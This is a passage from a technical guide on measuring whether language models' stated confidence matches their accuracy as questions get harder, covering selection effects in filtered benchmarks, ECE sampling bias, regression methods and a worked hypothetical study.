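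This model lacks information about which questions are hard. If it had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, no question would be harder for it than another, and any difference between "hard" and "easy" questions would be luck. The table shows the calibration gap a study would measure in each case, either on a new run or on the same run used to sort the questions. In the rows for ten earlier runs, a question is "hard" if the model answered it correctly in at most seven of them.

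| Questions sorted by | Group | Gap if every chance is 0.7 | Gap if half are 0.5 and half 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same run | hard | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| The same run | easy | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| One earlier run | hard | 0 | +0.13 |
| One earlier run | easy | 0 | −0.06 |
| Ten earlier runs | hard | 0 | +0.17 |
| Ten earlier runs | easy | 0 | −0.18 |
| The true chance | hard | no hard group | +0.20 |
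| The true chance | easy | no easy group | −0.20 |

When a study uses the same run to group questions and measure calibration, a false trend caused only by chance looks identical to the effect of missing information. Fresh data remove the false trend but not the effect of missing information, and using more earlier runs brings the estimate of that effect closer to its true size. These changes reflect regression to the mean. An extreme result that is partly luck is usually less extreme when repeated, because only the part that was not luck remains.

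A single run is an unreliable way to label a question's difficulty, even with very strong models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models simple tasks in groups of four related prompts. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they succeeded consistently across repeated runs and related prompts in only 85.8% of the groups. Labelling questions by one attempt would therefore mark some easy questions as hard.

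Some models give almost the same answer every time. If the model in the first example repeats its 30 wrong answers on every run, the gap on those questions stays at +0.70 no matter how often the researcher tests it. But a model could avoid that gap only if its confidence showed exactly which of its answers were wrong. The test is fair only if someone could identify the hard questions without knowing how the tested model did on them.

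### Two ways to read the same slope

Missing information is enough to produce a hard-easy effect, even without any special tendency to be overconfident on hard questions. Krueger and Heck illustrate this in *The End of Overconfidence* with 5,000 simulated people. Their true scores and their estimates of those scores both average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the two correlate at 0.55. People who score 35 therefore estimate about 42 on average, and people who score 65 estimate about 58. The low scorers overestimate themselves because the estimates are only partly accurate, not because anyone in the simulation is biased towards optimism.

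A psychologist therefore can't infer from the slope whether hard questions trigger wishful thinking. Juslin and colleagues accept that this kind of trend is more genuine than one caused by measurement error, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people process information.

The slope has a different meaning for someone who asks only hard questions. If the model states 70% confidence in every answer, and a specialist's questions all come from the half that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the specialist will find it overconfident by 20 points. Its underconfidence on other people's questions does not reduce that error.

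The cause also matters to developers, because lowering the model's confidence on every question would fix its overconfidence on the harder half but worsen its underconfidence on the easier half. The model needs to distinguish the two kinds of question. If it gave 50% confidence on the harder half and 90% on the easier half, both gaps would disappear, and the AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.74.

### Benchmarks made from questions that models failed

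Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example, because its filter let through only questions that leading models had failed. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors report that a multiple-choice question passed only if the models' average score was worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

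The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". But on its leaderboard page for the exam, Scale AI interprets accuracy below 10% combined with calibration errors above 80% as strong evidence that the models make things up.

Selection alone could produce figures close to these. About 19% of the attempts produced a question that got past the models. Suppose a single model had been used, and it had answered the other 81% correctly and given 81% confidence on every attempt. It would have been perfectly calibrated over all the attempts. If it then got 5% right on a new run of the surviving questions, its gap on those questions would be +76 points. The real models' accuracy before the filter was probably lower, because the filter used several models and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Measuring how much of the overconfidence is due to selection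 would also require the models' confidence on the rejected questions.

Bad luck explains little of the result. If the models had failed these questions mostly by chance, they would have done much better on a new run, but their scores on the finished exam stayed very low (2.7% for GPT-4o, for example). The organisers attribute the few correct answers to inconsistent guessing and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not good evidence of progress.

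The filter affects models released after the exam less, because nobody could have used them in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a calibration error of 72% with 21.6% accuracy, while GPT-5 had a calibration error of 50% with 25.3% accuracy. The filter still affects these models to the extent that they share mistakes with the older ones. Comparing them with the older models also favors them, because the filter did not target their own errors.

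The rule for multiple-choice questions can also make a reasonable guess overconfident. A model that knows nothing about a five-option question can reasonably give 20% confidence, but that is too high if the filter keeps only questions on which models score below 20%. Such a filter favours questions with a tempting wrong option, as quiz writers do when they ask about New York and Rome, and it also lets through questions with wrong answer keys.

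These results show that models can be very confident in wrong answers to expert questions. They don't measure how overconfident a model would be on the questions experts ordinarily ask, which aren't filtered to remove those a model can answer. Comparing the exam with an easier, unfiltered benchmark therefore mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of selection.

### Removing questions that have become easy

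Benchmarks also change after publication. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, updated the set of benchmarks behind its overall ranking. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions. It also removed questions from its own test of factual knowledge if it had made them public or if they had become so easy that they no longer separated models. It added new questions and revised ambiguous or faulty ones.

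Removing easy questions makes a ranking more informative, but it can change the calibration gap even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 questions every time, with 95% confidence, and gets half of the other 60 right, with 65% confidence.

| Version | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70% | 77% | +7 points |
| Easy questions removed | 60 | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

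Someone who compared last year's gap with this year's would think overconfidence had doubled. Running both models on the same version of the benchmark avoids the mistake.

### Keeping selection out of the result

The most reliable way to avoid false trends is to measure difficulty with other models, as in an IRT panel, so that luck in the tested model's answers can't affect which questions count as hard. Trends caused by missing information will remain, and they should, because users can encounter them too.

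Some studies need to know what is hard for the tested model itself. They can use separate runs:

1. Run the model 20 times on every question, with the randomness switched on, and record its confidence each time.
2. Sort the questions by accuracy on the ten odd-numbered runs.
3. Measure the calibration gap in each group on the ten even-numbered runs.
4. Swap the two sets of runs, repeat the analysis and average the results.

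The sorting must not use the even-numbered runs, even to drop questions on which the model was inconsistent. If the model's answers hardly vary between runs, separate runs add little information, and the researcher can split the questions instead, as Klayman and colleagues did. In a study of 40 topics with 50 questions each, the researcher would use 25 questions from each topic to estimate how hard the topic is and the other 25 to measure the gap. This shows whether the model is overconfident on hard topics, but not whether it is overconfident on individual hard questions.

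Researchers should write down the rules for choosing questions before anyone sees the tested model's answers. The 300 city pairs are a good example, since the researchers defined the population, drew from it at random and used every pair they drew. If random questions would be too easy, researchers can filter them with models outside the study. They should keep the rejected questions and report how many there were.

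Researchers who have to use a filtered benchmark can retest the result on unselected questions from the same source, without testing every rejected question. Suppose a model failed 300 of 1,000 submitted questions and solved 700. A researcher studies all 300 failures, on which the model's average confidence was 70%, and a random 70 of the successes, on which it was 80%. Each sampled success represents ten successes, so it gets a weight of 10.

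| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 failures | 0% | 70% | +70 points |
| All 370, unweighted | 19% | 72% | +53 points |
| All 370, weighted | 70% | 77% | +7 points |

Only the weighted figure estimates how overconfident the model was on the questions people submitted. To look for a trend, the researcher would measure difficulty independently of these answers and apply the same weights within each difficulty level.

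## Running the analysis and reading published results

A study of calibration and difficulty should start from a written claim that names the model, the confidence signal, the kind of questions and the difficulty measure. An example is "On clear questions about equally familiar subjects, this model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by more when fewer other models answer correctly." Researchers should also decide in advance on the difficulty scale, the selection rules, how to divide the questions into levels and how to score refusals. The last two choices can change the trend.

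### From the plot to the statistics

The analysis begins by plotting average confidence and accuracy as separate lines against difficulty. The gap between them can grow by 20 points because accuracy fell while confidence stayed flat, or because confidence rose while accuracy stayed flat. The plot narrows down the explanations, since a wrong answer key can change accuracy but not confidence.

The signed gap comes next, with an interval at each level. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average, which here applies to the difference between confidence and result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) on each question:

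standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. The standard error of the change in the gap between an easy and a hard set is the square root of the sum of the two sets' squared standard errors.

Studies need a rule for scoring refusals because models tend to refuse hard questions. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of 100 hard questions and would get 40 right, but it refuses 30 that it would have got wrong. Leaving those 30 out raises accuracy to 40 out of 70, or 57%, and shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 points to 13. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this on a four-option test by scoring each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

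A full analysis also includes ECE, the Brier score and AUROC at each difficulty level. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a *proper* score: its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% gives 0.25. ECE lacks this property, and some methods in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reduced ECE simply by lowering confidence on all questions.

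A model can do well on a proper scoring rule even when most of its answers are wrong. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.42, but its Chinese Brier score of 0.196 was its second best among the languages other than English. Most of its Chinese answers were wrong, and the accuracy term of the Brier score is very small when accuracy is near zero.

AUROC has to be calculated separately for each difficulty level. If a model gives 88% confidence to every easy question and 80% to every hard one, its AUROC is 0.50 within each set. If it gets 83% of 300 easy questions and 55% of 300 hard ones right, pooling the sets raises its AUROC to 0.66, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers within each set.

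### Chance errors in ECE

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because it counts a chance deviation in either direction as an error. In a calibrated group of n answers with confidence p, the expected error is about:

0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Answers in the group | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.70 | Confidence 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
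| 500 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Sampling noise can make calibration look worse on hard questions for two reasons. First, studies often have fewer hard questions than easy ones, and a perfectly calibrated group of answers at 0.70 confidence shows an error of 0.08 on average with 20 answers but only 0.016 with 500. Second, accuracy on hard questions tends to be closer to 50%, where this error is larger even if the sets are the same size.

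Small samples inflate ECE most where calibration is good, which makes comparisons between difficulty levels hard to interpret. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known calibration and found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated ones. The bias is much smaller for a badly calibrated model, such as the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), whose average ECE fell only from 0.263 in samples of 50 questions to 0.240 in samples of 500.

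Using the same number of questions at every difficulty level helps. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend confidence groups that contain equal numbers of answers instead of spanning equal widths. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes a debiased ECE that subtracts an estimate of the chance error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the corrected values can be slightly negative.

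A simulation can show how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. The researcher keeps the model's confidence figures, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its confidence as the probability of being right, calculates ECE, and repeats this several hundred times. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, did this for Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options. In 95% of the simulations, ECE stayed below about 0.05 for a group of 681 questions and below 0.20 for a group of 25. A measured ECE of 0.15 would therefore be clear evidence of miscalibration in the large group but not in the small one.

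Khan and Misri also show why calibration needs to be reported separately for each question format. Laya had a pooled ECE of 0.073, but it was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. The average ECE across question types was 0.143.

### A regression for several explanations at once

A logistic regression can estimate how correctness depends on confidence, difficulty, familiarity and ambiguity together. It uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

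log-odds of a right answer = a + b × log-odds of confidence + c × difficulty + d × familiarity + e × ambiguity

Difficulty and familiarity are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ambiguity is 1 for an ambiguous question and 0 for a clear one. Confidence of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a value such as 1% or 99%. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy at every level of difficulty, familiarity and ambiguity would have b = 1 and all other coefficients equal to zero.

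- **a, the baseline.** If b is 1, a negative value means overconfidence on clear questions of average difficulty and familiarity.
- **b, confidence.** A value between 0 and 1 usually means that confidence is too extreme. At 0, confidence adds nothing to what the other three already tell about correctness.
- **c, difficulty.** A negative value means that answers given with the same confidence are right less often on harder questions. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = −0.5, clear answers given with 80% confidence on subjects of average familiarity are right 80% of the time at average difficulty, 71% at one standard deviation above it and 60% at two.
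- **d, familiarity.** A positive value means that equal confidence deserves more trust on familiar subjects.
- **e, ambiguity.** A negative value means that the scoring fails more answers to ambiguous questions at the same confidence. A generous key can make it positive.

Adding a term for confidence multiplied by difficulty tests whether confidence becomes less informative as questions get harder.

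The coefficient c differs from the calibration trend, and it can be negative even when the gap is zero at every difficulty level. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions right and states 70% or 90% confidence at random. On hard questions, it gets 60% right and states 50% or 70% at random. Its gap is zero on both sets, but answers given with 70% confidence are right 80% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, so c is negative. Someone who knows a question is hard should therefore trust a stated 70% less, even though the model is not overconfident on hard questions on average.

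To estimate the trend itself, the researcher fits a linear regression to the gap on each question:

confidence − result = g₀ + g₁ × difficulty + g₂ × familiarity + g₃ × ambiguity

Here g₁ is the change in overconfidence for each unit of difficulty, holding familiarity and ambiguity constant.

Standard errors in both regressions need clustering by question if the model answers each question more than once. Ten answers to one question share its wording, answer key and difficulty, so they carry less information than answers to ten questions. If the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, as in an example by Miller, treating ten answers per question as independent gives a standard error half its true size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language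 models are 40% to 60% too small.

One remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, and refit the regression each time. Another is a mixed-effects model, which gives every question its own baseline. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this model assumes the same level of similarity within every cluster, which may not hold in real data. Questions about the same text form a larger cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error.

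### A worked study

In a hypothetical study, a model answers 300 easy and 300 hard questions once each. All the questions are clearly worded, and their difficulty is estimated from other models' answers. The model's average confidence is 88% on the easy set and 80% on the hard set. According to the answer key, it gets 249 easy questions and 165 hard ones right, for accuracies of 83% and 55%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore 5 percentage points on the easy set and 25 on the hard set.

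Two experts then check the answer key for all 600 questions without seeing the model's results. They find no faults in the easy set and 40 faulty keys in the hard set. The model had been marked wrong on 39 of those 40 questions and right on one. Removing the 40 questions leaves 164 right answers out of 260 in the hard set, or 63%, and a gap of 0.17.

Familiar subjects also make up a larger share of the easy questions (225 of 300) than of the remaining hard ones (130 of 260).

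| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar | 225 | 88% | 88% | 0.00 |
| Easy, unfamiliar | 75 | 88% | 68% | 0.20 |
| Hard, familiar | 130 | 80% | 73% | 0.07 |
| Hard, unfamiliar | 130 | 80% | 53% | 0.27 |

To equalise familiarity, the researcher reweights the hard questions to match the easy ones, at 75% familiar and 25% unfamiliar. The hard gap becomes 0.75 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.12. The linear regression gives the same answer, with coefficients of 0.07 for difficulty and 0.20 for unfamiliarity.

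| Stage | Easy gap | Hard gap | Rise | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Faulty keys removed | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Familiarity equalised | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

The intervals assume that confidence varies little within each group. The last interval starts at −0.004, so the study can't rule out either that difficulty has no effect of its own or that it has a 14-point effect. Claiming that calibration does not depend on difficulty would therefore be as unjustified as claiming the original 20-point effect. An accurate report would give the 7-point estimate with its interval and state that faulty keys and unfamiliar subjects accounted for most of the original rise. The split between those two can depend on which correction is made first.

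Settling the matter takes more data. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing language models, calculates how many questions a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. In this example, detecting a true rise of 7 points requires about 680 questions at each level.

Sampling several answers to each question helps only if the answers vary. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of the average, as much as doubling the number of questions would. Counting ten identical runs as independent data would shrink the interval to 0.05 to 0.09 and make the effect look certain.

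### School levels from MMLU to GPQA

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, defined difficulty by educational level. Their high-school and college questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and their expert questions come from GPQA. With a plain request for an answer and a confidence figure, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Subject | High school: accuracy, ECE | College: accuracy, ECE | Expert: accuracy, ECE |
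|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 72.0%, 0.206 | 67.0%, 0.253 | 43.3%, 0.434 |
| Chemistry | 79.0%, 0.125 | 59.0%, 0.311 | 35.0%, 0.485 |
| Biology | 94.8%, 0.029 | 95.7%, 0.040 | 68.6%, 0.201 |

The school labels are a weak measure of difficulty. College biology was no harder than high-school biology for GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on college physics (52.0%) than on high-school physics (48.7%). The increase in GPT-4o's ECE from high-school to college physics could also be due to chance.

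The jump at expert level is too large for chance or the small-sample bias of ECE to explain. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but Xu and colleagues also report average confidence for four other models. For Llama 3.2 90B, average confidence in physics fell from 92.4% at high-school level to 83.2% at expert level, while accuracy fell from 65.3% to 40.0%. Its overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) rose from 27 to 43 points.

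Wrong answer keys alone are unlikely to explain the 18-point difference in GPT-4o's ECE between college and expert physics. Roughly 18% of the GPQA keys would have to be wrong on questions that the model had answered correctly. Familiarity is a more plausible alternative to difficulty, since MMLU is older and many of its questions appear in public training data. GPQA's questions were also meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Regression cannot separate these effects from difficulty here, because all of the expert questions and none of the others come from GPQA. Comparing easier and harder questions within GPQA would avoid the problem.

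The trend also depends on how the researchers ask for confidence. When they asked GPT-4o how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, separately from having it answer them, its ECE in physics rose only from 0.147 to 0.211 across the three levels. Xu and colleagues report that this method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4%, but the average across the nine individual results fell from 0.232 to 0.132, or 43%. The averages printed for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to have been swapped.

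These 2024 models were more miscalibrated on GPQA than on MMLU, but the results don't show how much of the difference comes from difficulty.

### Standard and hard tasks in *Beyond Confidence*

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and defined a task's difficulty by its source. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and the hard tasks come from newer benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The gap between scaled confidence and accuracy averaged 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. The gap was larger on the hard tasks for all 12 models, by 12 to 40 points.

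Agreement among 12 models makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but all of them faced the same questions and scoring, so any fault in those would affect them all. Several explanations remain:

- **The confidence scale.** A rating of 8 is not a stated probability of 80%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues rescaled each model's ratings so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. If they did this separately for the two sets, a rating of 8 could mean 0.60 where the lowest rating was 5 and 0.78 where it was 1.
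- **Scoring.** Many standard tasks supply the options. The questions from Humanity's Last Exam required an exact match with the key, which the researchers acknowledge may be stricter than the exam's own scoring.
- **Answer keys and selection.** They took the chemistry and biology questions from an audited subset of Humanity's Last Exam, but not the physics and mathematics ones. The exam's filter had also kept only questions that earlier models failed.
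- **Subject matter.** The hard set has different tasks, and its multilingual questions include languages such as Wolof and Yoruba.

Humanity's Last Exam supplies about a quarter of the hard questions, so wrong answer keys and strict scoring on that exam can explain only part of the 22-point rise in the average gap. Even if they had together lowered accuracy on those questions by 30 points, correcting them would raise accuracy on the whole hard set by only 7 or 8 points. The exam's filter could have a larger effect because it changes which questions are in the set.

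Other measures of calibration moved differently. The resolution term of the Brier score, which reflects discrimination, rose from an average of 0.011 to 0.020 and increased in ten of the 12 models. The models did not necessarily recognise their errors better, because the hard set pools tasks on which accuracy varies widely. GPT-5.2 mini, for example, scored 74% on causal reasoning and 9% on science questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Giving higher ratings to the causal questions than to the science questions would be enough to raise resolution, just as pooling easy and hard questions raises AUROC.

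Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a regression similar to the one above. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the tested models, rated each question's difficulty for people and for language models. When they controlled for prompt and response length, the average standardised coefficient for confidence on the standard tasks was 0.58. When they controlled for the two difficulty ratings instead, it was 0.25. Much of the information that confidence provides about correctness is therefore available to another model from the question alone. The published tables omit the coefficient for difficulty, so readers can't tell from them whether answers given with equal confidence are less likely to be correct on harder questions.

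The researchers could run a stronger test with the same data. Every question has a difficulty rating, so they could plot the gap against difficulty within each task, where the source, format and scoring stay the same.

### Extending a trend to questions without keys

Researchers can ask a model for its confidence on an open problem, but they can't measure its accuracy. It is therefore better to extrapolate accuracy and subtract it from the observed confidence than to extrapolate the gap between the two. A straight line fitted to the gap can also rise above the confidence, which would imply negative accuracy.

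The estimate rests on four assumptions:

1. The difficulty measure works without a key and places open and solved questions on the same scale.
2. Accuracy keeps falling in the same way beyond the hardest question in the data.
3. The open questions resemble the solved ones in familiarity, clarity and format, or the researcher can adjust for the differences.
4. The way people choose open questions does not favour those on which the model is unusually wrong.

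Even if all four hold, random error grows quickly. In the worked study, the corrected gap rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Extending this rise in a straight line gives a gap of 0.19 on questions that are harder by the same amount again, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.32.

Researchers can test the extrapolation on questions that have answer keys. They set aside the hardest ones, fit the trend on the rest, write down a prediction with an interval, and only then score the hardest questions. The gap in difficulty should be about as large as the gap to the open questions, because accurate extrapolation across a small gap is weak evidence that it will work across a large one.

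The results of Xu and colleagues allow a rough version. They report ECE but not GPT-4o's average confidence, so the rehearsal has to extend ECE itself. It treats the three school levels as equally spaced and draws a line through the high-school and college results:

| Subject | Predicted ECE, expert | Measured ECE, expert | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.134 too low |
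| Chemistry | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.012 too high |
| Biology | 0.051 | 0.201 | 0.150 too low |

Across the three subjects and the three main models, eight of nine predictions were too low, by 0.10 to 0.34. The method would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on chemistry. In physics, much of the error came from assuming that difficulty levels were equally spaced. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 5 points from high school to college and by 24 from college to expert level. A scale based on measured differences in difficulty between questions might have predicted the result better, but the change from MMLU to GPQA would still have violated the third assumption.

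That change makes the rehearsal more realistic, because open questions also come from a different source than exam questions. Khan and Misri found that correcting Laya's confidence helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when they tested it on random questions from the same pool, but only 21 on a question set they had left out entirely. A rehearsal should therefore set aside whole benchmarks or subjects as well as the hardest questions. If its predictions fail on those questions, the researcher has no good basis for quantifying overconfidence in open problems.
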